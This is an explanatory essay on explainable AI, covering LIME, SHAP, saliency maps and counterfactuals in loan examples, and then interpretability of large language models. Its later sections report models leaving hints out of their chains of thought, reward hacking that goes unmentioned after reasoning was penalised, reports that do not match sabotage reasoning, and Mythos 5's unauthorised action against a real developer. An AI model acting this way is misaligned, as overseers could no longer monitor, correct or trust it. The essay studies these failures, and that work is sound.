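4. It fits a simple model to the recorded outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, and presents the weights as the explanation.

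In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-\text{dist}(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here *f* is the opaque model, *x* is the original case and *z* is a variation on it. The term Ω(*g*) penalises complexity in the simple model *g*, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood that *g* has to fit.

The lender's three facts allow only eight possible applicants, so LIME could include them all. If the squared distance is the number of facts changed, the explanation depends on σ as follows:

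| Neighbourhood | Steady job | Low debt | No missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow (σ = 0.5) | +10 | +20.5 | +0.5 |
| Medium (σ = 1) | +10 | +28.1 | +8.1 |
| Wide (σ = 2) | +10 | +33.1 | +13.1 |
| All eight cases count equally | +10 | +35 | +15 |

In a very narrow neighbourhood, missed payments hardly matter, because clearing them would not help this applicant while her debt is high. In a wide one, the simple model must also fit people with low debt, for whom a clean record adds 30 points, so some of that value appears in her explanation. The lender's formula does not determine which width, σ, is right. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned that fitting these simple models involves several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

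Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful by applying it to models they could read. They trained models to classify product reviews using at most ten words per review, so they knew which words had mattered. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of them. The result is encouraging, but it came from simple models, because the right answer isn't known for opaque ones.

LIME was also good at exposing models' faults. One program sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and was right 94 percent of the time on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. On websites about the same subjects, its accuracy was only 57 percent. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did.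 They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations and three did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the pictures again without the explanations, so some of the change may have come from thinking longer.

### SHAP

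SHAP takes its method from game theory. Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who contributed to it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to a model's inputs. The explanation starts from a base value, the output one would expect without knowing anything about the applicant, and adds the facts about her one at a time. Each fact gets the credit or blame for the change in the score when it is added. Because the change can depend on which facts came before, SHAP averages over every possible order:

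$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

*F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is a set of inputs already added, and *f*(*S*) is the expected output when only those inputs are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before input *i*.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the base value comes from a single reference customer who has all three advantages and scores 80. The applicant also has a steady job, so *J* accounts for none of the difference. The other two facts can be added in either order:

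| Order | Change due to high debt | Change due to missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 80 to 30, or −50 | 30 to 30, or 0 |
| Missed payments first | 50 to 30, or −20 | 80 to 50, or −30 |
| Average | −35 | −15 |

The explanation is therefore *J* 0, *D* −35 and *P* −15.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up a contribution from each input, only Shapley values combine local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the contributions and the base value add up to the model's actual output, as they do here (80 − 35 − 15 = 30). LIME does not guarantee this. The simple model in the last row of the LIME table would give the applicant 22.5 points, not 30. Missingness means that an absent input is assigned a contribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other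 inputs are, the contribution assigned to that input does not fall.

These properties do not determine which customer the applicant should be compared with. If the reference customer has none of the advantages and scores 20, the values are *J* +10, *D* 0 and *P* 0, so nothing seems to count against the applicant, even though the lender has just refused her. Both explanations are correct, since one accounts for the 50 points she lacks compared with an ideal customer and the other for the 10 points she has over the worst one.

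SHAP usually averages over many people. If half of the lender's customers have each advantage, independently of the others, the average score is 42.5 and her values are *J* +5, *D* −13.75 and *P* −3.75. If the lender later attracts customers with lower debts, the explanation of her score will change even though the score stays the same. American lenders similarly choose a comparison group to find the principal reasons for a refusal.

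Exact Shapley values also become hard to compute as the number of inputs grows. Three yes-or-no inputs have eight combinations, but 20 have more than a million. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if the variations receive a particular set of weights, which lets programs estimate the values from a sample of combinations. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), Martens, Shmueli and colleagues warn that these estimates may be unstable, so a lender who runs SHAP twice with different random seeds could get different sets of important inputs for the same applicant.

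### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of an image mattered to a classifier, usually as bright or coloured areas. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score *S* for a class, such as "7", would change if a pixel became slightly brighter:

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

The digit network described earlier has 400 input pixels, so its map is a square of 400 such numbers. If we treat the three facts in the lender's formula as continuous, the gradient is 10 for *J*, 20 + 30*P* = 20 for *D* and 30*D* = 0 for *P*. LIME's coefficients approach these values as its neighbourhood shrinks.

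Gradients have a weakness called saturation. If a network's score for 7 is already near its maximum, brightening one pixel may barely change it, even if the pixel is in the 7's top bar. Some methods therefore multiply each gradient by the input. For the applicant, this gives *J* 10, *D* 0 and *P* 0. Her high debt disappears from the explanation because the lender happens to record it as a zero. Black pixels, also zeros, disappear from image explanations too.

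Another method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline input *x̄*, often an all-black image, to the actual one:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 S_i'\big((1-t)\,\bar{x} + t\,x\big)\,dt$$

Here *i* is one pixel, *S*ᵢ′ is the gradient for that pixel, and *t* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual image. In the loan example, this method gives the same answers as SHAP: 0, −35 and −15 with the ideal customer as the baseline, and 10, 0 and 0 with the worst one. It therefore has the same problem of choosing a baseline.

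Other variants are designed to produce cleaner maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many slightly noisy copies of the image. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, and GradCAM uses one of the network's later layers to produce a coarser map.

Even a correct saliency map shows only where the important pixels are, so users have to work out for themselves what the network found there. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, give the example of a radiologist who has found a lesion on a mammogram and must decide whether to order a biopsy. A good saliency map highlights the lesion she has already seen but doesn't show what the network found in it.

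### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a decision by describing the smallest change in a person's circumstances that would have led to a different one. In their example, a borrower who was refused a loan learns that she earned £30,000 and would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000. She can use this explanation without understanding the model, and the lender does not have to publish the model.

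Finding such a statement is a search problem. Training adjusts a model's parameters to fit fixed data, whereas this search keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the data:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here *x* is the actual applicant, *x′* the altered one, *y′* the desired output and *d* the distance between the two applicants. The program repeatedly solves for *x′* and raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

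$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely people differ on input *k*. An extra £1,000 counts as a small change where incomes vary a lot. This kind of distance also tends to favour changing only a few inputs, which makes the explanation shorter.

The smallest change that would reverse the applicant's refusal is lowering her debt, which alone raises her score to exactly 50. Clearing only her missed payments leaves it at 30, although SHAP attributed a 15-point reduction to them.

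A careless search can suggest impossible changes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, entrance exam score and earlier grade average. They then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. One version of the search proposed raising a student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, and another gave students fractional or negative values for race. Restricting race to its two recorded values and rescaling the distance measure solved most of these problems. Images are harder to handle because the same kind of search can make a network misclassify a picture through changes too small to see, which explain nothing to a viewer.

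The experiment also exposed a bias. The counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. Those for white students left race unchanged, even though the same network made their predictions. A counterfactual can therefore be evidence that race affected a decision, but the omission of race is not evidence that it was irrelevant.

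Omissions can mislead the loan applicant too, because a counterfactual assumes that everything else stays the same. Hers did not mention her job, but if she pays off her debt by selling the car she needs for work and then loses that job, she will score 40 and the lender will refuse her again.

### Using the answers to improve or contest

| Method | Steady job | Low debt | No missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
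| LIME, very narrow neighbourhood | +10 | +20.5 | +0.5 |
| LIME, all cases equal | +10 | +35 | +15 |
| SHAP, against the ideal customer | 0 | −35 | −15 |
| SHAP, against the worst customer | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | Keep | Change | Keep as it is |

LIME's numbers estimate what each advantage is worth, while SHAP's divide up the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score. An applicant could easily confuse the two. If she reads SHAP's −15 as the number of points she would gain by catching up on her payments, she may start there and gain nothing. Low debt alone would gain her 20 points, not 35. Only the sum of the two SHAP values matches what she would gain, which is 50 points for fixing both problems. The counterfactual gives her the best first step, but it doesn't show her that a clean record would then raise her score from 50 to 80 and protect her against a small setback.

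To contest the decision, she needs to know which records to check. If the high debt belongs to somebody else, correcting it will reverse the refusal, and both the counterfactual and SHAP's comparison with the ideal customer point to the debt. Correcting a mistake in her payment record will not reverse this refusal, though it may matter the next time she applies. SHAP's comparison with the worst customer gives her no reason to check either record.

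She might also object to the rule itself, since it seems harsh to give people no credit for paying on time unless they also owe little. None of the five rows reveals this rule, because a single number per fact cannot show that the effect of one fact depends on another. Several counterfactuals could reveal it by showing that low debt alone brings her to 50, a clean record alone leaves her at 30, and both together bring her to 80. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals for similar reasons. They would also provide them after favourable decisions, and whether or not a person was involved in the decision. This goes further than the EU's top court did when it suggested that a counterfactual might satisfy the GDPR.

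But the lender decides which counterfactuals to send. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender telling a woman that she would have been approved if she had earned more, spent ten more years in her job and asked for a much smaller loan. The lender leaves out the simpler fact that she would also have been approved if she were a man. Counterfactuals can also reveal more than the lender wants, such as the exact income at which it starts approving people. So the lender has a business reason to be selective even if it is not hiding discrimination.

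### Maps that survive a scrambled network

A real black box has no known formula to check an explanation against, so researchers have looked for tests that a faithful method should pass. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map, and they tested this in two ways.

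For the parameter test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until nothing learned was left. They also randomised single layers and left the rest intact. For the data test, they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled "4", and trained a new network on the result. This network could reach more than 95 percent accuracy on the training pictures only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. The experiments included a large network for photographs and smaller ones for digits and items of clothing.

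When Adebayo and colleagues randomised parts of a network, maps based on plain gradients and on GradCAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, gave nearly the same maps however much of the network was randomised. Such a method cannot help anyone find a fault in a network, because it would produce the same picture for a network that had learned nothing. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a photograph without any training. They had looked convincing because people expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline.

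Randomising the top layers soon scrambled which pixels counted for the class and which against it in maps from Integrated Gradients and the method that multiplies gradients by inputs. But the bird was still visible, because both methods multiply by the input image. The numbers depended on the network, but someone who judged the maps by eye could have missed the change.

Passing the test does not prove that a map is right, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned whether failing it was as serious as it seemed, since the choice of images might have affected the results. It used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to recognise only one of them. A good map should highlight the object that the network was trained on. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.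 Researchers still treat passing the randomisation test as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new type of image classifier, whose maps changed considerably when its parameters were randomised.

### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared explanation methods. The researchers first interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. To compare explanations, the data scientists looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. They mostly ignored the exact values, which they considered incomparable.

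Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations have in common:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

When SHAP compares the refused applicant with the ideal customer, the top two facts are debt and missed payments. LIME with a narrow neighbourhood instead gives debt and the steady job. The two lists share one fact out of two, so their agreement is 0.5.

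The researchers applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets: defendants scored by COMPAS, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse for the loan data, which has 20 inputs. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. Agreement varied more on photographs. LIME and SHAP, which both worked with patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank single pixels.

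An online study by Krishna and colleagues suggested that users have no reliable way to choose between conflicting explanations. The study showed 25 participants pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. In about a third of cases, participants chose an explanation because they thought the method was better in general, and in another third because the result matched their intuition. The second reason is worrying because someone who keeps only the explanations that sound right will never discover that a model's predictions rest on bad reasons. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method. Five had no way of resolving them, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

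Explanations can disagree and still be faithful to the model. Those given for the refused applicant disagree, yet each correctly answers some question about the lender's formula. The data scientists had no way to tell which question each method had answered. For the same reason, agreement between two methods would not prove that they were right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed including agreement between explanation methods in a model's training, so that developers could control how much the methods disagreed. This may make models easier to explain, but a bank would still need to check whether the agreed reasons were the real ones.

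### What an attribution leaves open

Debt can still matter to the refused applicant's score even though its SHAP value is 0 in the comparison with the worst customer. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this mismatch between attribution and importance is a general problem for methods that are "complete" and "linear", including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Complete means that the contributions add up to the difference between this output and the baseline. Linear means that if each input affects the output separately, its contribution is the same as if it were the only input.

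A model with a single input shows the problem with completeness. Suppose a lender scores people only on income, the average score is 40, and an applicant gets 45. Completeness requires attributing the full difference, +5, to income. The attribution is the same whether the score rises or falls with income at that point, so the applicant can't use it to tell whether a raise would improve her score.

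Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to models with many inputs. They imagined a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two possibilities, for example that a raise would increase the score or that it would lower it. Sensitivity and specificity measure how reliably she recognises each possibility when it is true, in the worst case over all models. The theorem limits them to

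$$\text{Specificity} \leq 1 - \text{Sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which is the best this limit allows. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant and differ further away by just enough to receive the same attribution. It assumes that the model is flexible enough to behave in these ways, as neural networks are, and that the inputs are continuous. The loan example uses yes-or-no facts, so it only illustrates the theorem.

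Because the theorem concerns the worst case, real models might have been easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They moved one input at a time up and down by a tenth of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients, which use only the model's behaviour near a given case, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing.

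People do use Shapley values in this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took values near zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on survival. That conclusion may be correct, but it does not follow from the values. Similarly, a lender who tells an applicant to work on the input with the most negative SHAP value gives advice that the method does not support.

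There is a direct alternative, which is to change the input and run the model again. If a model's output changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in an input, then *n* random trials within a range δ will detect an effect of size ε with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With *L* = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, each trial has a 40 percent chance of success, so five trials find the effect 92 percent of the time. The number of trials needed rises steeply when several inputs have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 trials for ten pixels. A lender or an auditor can run that many, but a refused applicant cannot run the lender's model at all.

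Explanations can also be made to mislead, so a person who relies on one has to trust whoever produced it as well as the method.

### Later work and the call to move beyond XAI

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a further limit. When inputs are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Complete here means that the ranking puts every input in order, which differs from Bilodeau's sense. The core of the proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it. The proof relies on a point Rudin also made, that many models can fit the same data about equally well. People with high debts often miss payments too, so one credit model might rely mainly on debt and another, trained on the same records, mainly on missed payments. Faithful rankings for the two models would differ, so they would not be stable. The only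 way to avoid this conflict is to leave debt and missed payments unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

This is a problem for a lender that retrains its model every few months and must list its principal reasons in order. An applicant could work on the top reason for her first refusal and then be given a different top reason for her second, even though the way the lender judges people like her hasn't really changed. Grouping the related inputs under one reason would be more honest, though less specific.

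Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the field needs a paradigm shift. Their position paper has more than 40 contributors from universities and from companies including IBM, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. They identify 13 problems with post-hoc explanations. Four are symptoms, such as failing to produce well-founded trust, and nine are underlying causes. The most important cause is that an explanation that captures how a large network works is too complex for its users, while one they can understand leaves out or distorts what the network does. They also argue, as Rudin does, that if a simpler model were completely faithful to the original, the original would no longer be a black box.

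Critics also accuse explainable AI research of confusing explanations of a model with explanations of the world. Suppose a credit model uses age only to remove the effect of age from other inputs. A feature attribution may then rank age highly, although age has no relation to default. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. A reader would probably conclude that the lender considers older or younger people worse risks. The attribution is faithful to the model, which does use age, but it does not explain why people default. It might still be useful to an applicant who wants to contest the use of her age.

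Their alternative has four parts:

- **Interactive AI** would have communities of experts test and certify what systems do, instead of explaining each output.
- **AI epistemology** would study what kind of knowledge AI systems can provide.
- **User-sensible AI** would adapt systems to particular groups of users, often with an expert as intermediary.
- **Model-centred interpretability** would continue to study the insides of models, without claiming to explain the world.

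They accept that developers find the existing tools useful for debugging, and do not want to abandon them altogether. This fits the evidence from LIME, whose clearest successes were revealing that a text classifier relied on message headers and that a wolf detector relied on snow.

Counterfactuals largely avoid the dilemma about depth, as they do Rudin's objection, because they do not try to reproduce the model. Afroogh and colleagues aim their argument mainly at simplified copies of a model and measures of importance, where it is much stronger.

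Certification also would not tell the applicant whether her own debt record was wrong. London's argument from aspirin has the same weakness, and Afroogh and colleagues in effect repeat that argument with acetaminophen. They write that a system that was always right would need no explanations in practice, but by Vaassen's point about planning, the applicant would still want to know whether to pay off her debt or catch up on her payments first.

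## Explaining large language models

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring program with a large language model that reads an applicant's letter, her statements and her messages to customer service, then writes her a decision. Engineers call each word or part of a word a token. The probability that the model writes a particular reply *y* of *T* tokens to a conversation *x* is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

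so each token depends on the whole conversation and on everything the model has written so far.

Methods such as SHAP and LIME explain a single score by dividing it among the inputs, but a written refusal has no single score. They could estimate how much each token in the conversation contributed to each token in the reply, but a conversation of 3,000 tokens and a refusal of 200 would produce 600,000 numbers. Many of these would explain only the wording, such as why the model wrote "unfortunately" instead of "sorry". SHAP would also need an average conversation for comparison, and it is hard to say what that would be. A search for the smallest change that reverses the decision might find that changing a misplaced comma is enough. Models also usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same conversation may lead to a refusal on one run and an approval on the next.

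On the other hand, the applicant can ask a language model to explain its decision, which she could not do with a credit formula. Afroogh and colleagues call the answer a self-explanation. Researchers can also study the model's internal workings, or rerun an episode with some facts changed.

### What models write about their reasoning

A large language model can generate an explanation after its answer or a chain of thought before it. There is more reason to think the chain of thought is faithful, because the model uses it as input when generating the answer. But some of that text may not affect the answer, or the answer may depend on information that the text leaves out.

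In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested for such omissions. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer that mention the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

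The researchers also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. When the hint was information that the model should not have had, Claude mentioned it 41 percent of the time and R1 19 percent. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Some contained elaborate arguments for a wrong answer that the hint had suggested, which a reader would have found more convincing than a brief acknowledgement of the hint.

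The models did not need to write anything down to use these hints. Harder tasks may be different, because if a model can't solve a problem without written working, the working has to contain at least some of the real solution. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a Google DeepMind study which found that chains of thought are more faithful when a model needs them to complete the task. In one experiment, a model had to solve a difficult problem in one science while making its reasoning appear to be about another. Two Gemini models failed to fool another model that read their reasoning.

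Chains of thought are useful for catching misconduct even though they are incomplete. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. The paper found that a second model caught far more of these shortcuts when it read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and outputs. The second model could even be weaker than the one it monitored.

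Developers may be tempted to penalise a model whenever its chain of thought mentions a shortcut. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which this happened by accident, and give it as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

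| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26%, in relative terms |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61%, in relative terms |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating much less. If the number of shortcuts rose as fast as the signs of them, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the penalty could not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

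A developer can also cause this problem without penalising any particular words. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on open-source models, some with a KL penalty, a common way to keep a model close to its original behaviour during training. With this penalty, the models learned to cheat but wrote reasoning about actually solving the task. Perhaps the original models rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty discouraged the trained models from writing about it.

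A model's report to its user can also differ from its chain of thought. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined cases in which a model's earlier steps included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage. In 65 percent of these cases, Anthropic's Mythos Preview gave an account of its work that did not match its reasoning, compared with 5 to 8 percent for two other Claude models. The institute does not know why. A user who received only the final report, without the chain of thought, would not have seen the discrepancy.

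Future models may do less of their reasoning in words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the sequential reasoning typical of such models. A model that can work out more before writing each token needs to write down less of its reasoning.

### Features, circuits and interventions

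Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a model's internal parts produce its output. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to something people can name, such as French text or numbers ending in 6. To find features, researchers often train a second, simpler model to rebuild each list of activations *x* from a large dictionary of patterns:

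$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Here *d*ᵢ is a pattern, *f*ᵢ is how strongly it is present, and *b* is a constant. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but keeps most *f*'s at zero, so only a few patterns are active at once. Researchers then name each pattern based on the texts that activate it.

A circuit is a set of features that affect one another and together produce an output. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the circuit that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. Features for the approximate size of the two numbers led to an estimate near 92. Other features, for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

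When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The researchers found no sign that the model had used this method. It had learned to describe the method from the many explanations in its training data. Its ability to add developed separately, as training adjusted its parameters until its answers were right. A bank's language model might similarly learn to give the reasons that loan officers usually give, regardless of what had led to its decision.

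A circuit diagram could be wrong too, so researchers test it with an intervention, changing a feature inside the model and checking whether the output changes as the diagram predicts. For example, Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their diagram showed the model identifying Texas, then its capital, Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

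These methods explain only part of what a model does. The researchers reported that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for prompts of a few dozen words, a person needed hours to understand the circuit. The diagrams also depict a simplified replacement for the model, which leaves some of the computation unexplained. Rudin's objection to imitations of a black box also applies here, although interventions on the original model can catch some errors.

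### Are single neurons understandable?

Researchers would not need a simplified replacement if they could understand the model's own parts. The smallest parts are neurons, the hidden units described earlier. Most researchers had given up studying them one at a time, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

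In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata blames flaws in the design of early image models and weak tools for studying them. In one well-known early model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, raised the share to 99 to 100 percent. Cammarata now thinks that people can understand most neurons even in very large models, but presents this as a working hypothesis.

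Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, support part of this view. Earlier studies mostly looked at the texts that activated a neuron, whereas Shone and Dunlap looked at what the neuron contributed. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern *w* to the information passing through the model, multiplied by its activation *a*:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \sum_j a_j\,w_j$$

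One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 was active for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the Bible. Although the topics are unrelated, the neuron's output made the word "John" more likely in both cases. The first answer is John the Ripper, and the second is John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

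Knowing what each neuron contributes is far from enough to understand a model's answer. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

The number of neurons involved also grows with the size of the model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argue that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter for each token. When they kept the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in part of one model and switched off the rest, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each had to keep for its error to rise by no more than that. In Google's Gemma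 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest. The falling share is therefore of little help to an auditor, whose work depends on how many neurons there are to examine.

The two sides partly address different questions. Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap ask whether a neuron has a function that people can describe, and their evidence suggests that most neurons do. inneratom-ai asks how many neurons someone must consider to account for one token, and a refusal letter has hundreds of tokens. Programs that describe neurons automatically could do much of this work, but people would then have to trust those descriptions.

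Neurons already have some practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to help an auditor find behaviour that developers had deliberately hidden in test models. They also found that most of the methods they tested for training models to forget hazardous information seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than programs trained on labelled examples. All of these models had public weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders cannot tell whether the techniques work on companies' private models, whose designs are secret.

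### Replaying an episode with the facts changed

Replaying an incident can show which facts affected a model's behaviour without anyone tracing its neurons. UK AISI used this method after an incident in July 2026. The institute had given models cybersecurity exercises that required them to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted without authorisation against a real software developer unconnected to the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 exceeded the intended limits in nine of 43 runs.

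Mythos 5 had called the developer a "persona" during the exercise. One possible explanation was therefore that it had mistaken a real person for part of the simulation and would have stopped if it had known better. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this explanation at the institute:

1. They had the model summarise its work just before the unauthorised action. Software routinely makes such summaries during long tasks, when the full record becomes too long for a model to process.
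2. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the developer was a real person unconnected with the exercise.
3. They let the model continue from the edited summary, with another AI model simulating the internet so that no one could come to harm.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether the action would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

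With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the action would be harmful and out of bounds. But even with 16 clarifications, it continued in all 25 replays. After the institute added a section explicitly instructing the model not to act against the developer, the model continued in only three of 25.

Simple error therefore does not explain Mythos 5's conduct, at least in the replays. Clarifying the facts changed its answers but not its conduct, whereas a direct prohibition mostly did change its conduct. With only 25 replays per version, the test could have missed a small effect of the clarifications, since a model that continued 90 percent of the time would still have a 7 percent chance of continuing in all 25.

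The replays also show why asking a model about its conduct is unreliable. An investigator who had only asked Mythos 5 about the action would have concluded that the model recognized the action as wrong and would not go ahead. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in situations where they answered that continuing would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question, since the mismatch was clear in only three models when the institute asked just whether the developer was real.

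### Motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its conclusions depended partly on what would let it finish the task. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the developer was real. Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model in the comparison. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the developer's project, although many human programmers have such files. In 34 percent, it argued that the exercise must have a solution, assuming that acting against the developer was part of the exercise. In 12 percent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation.

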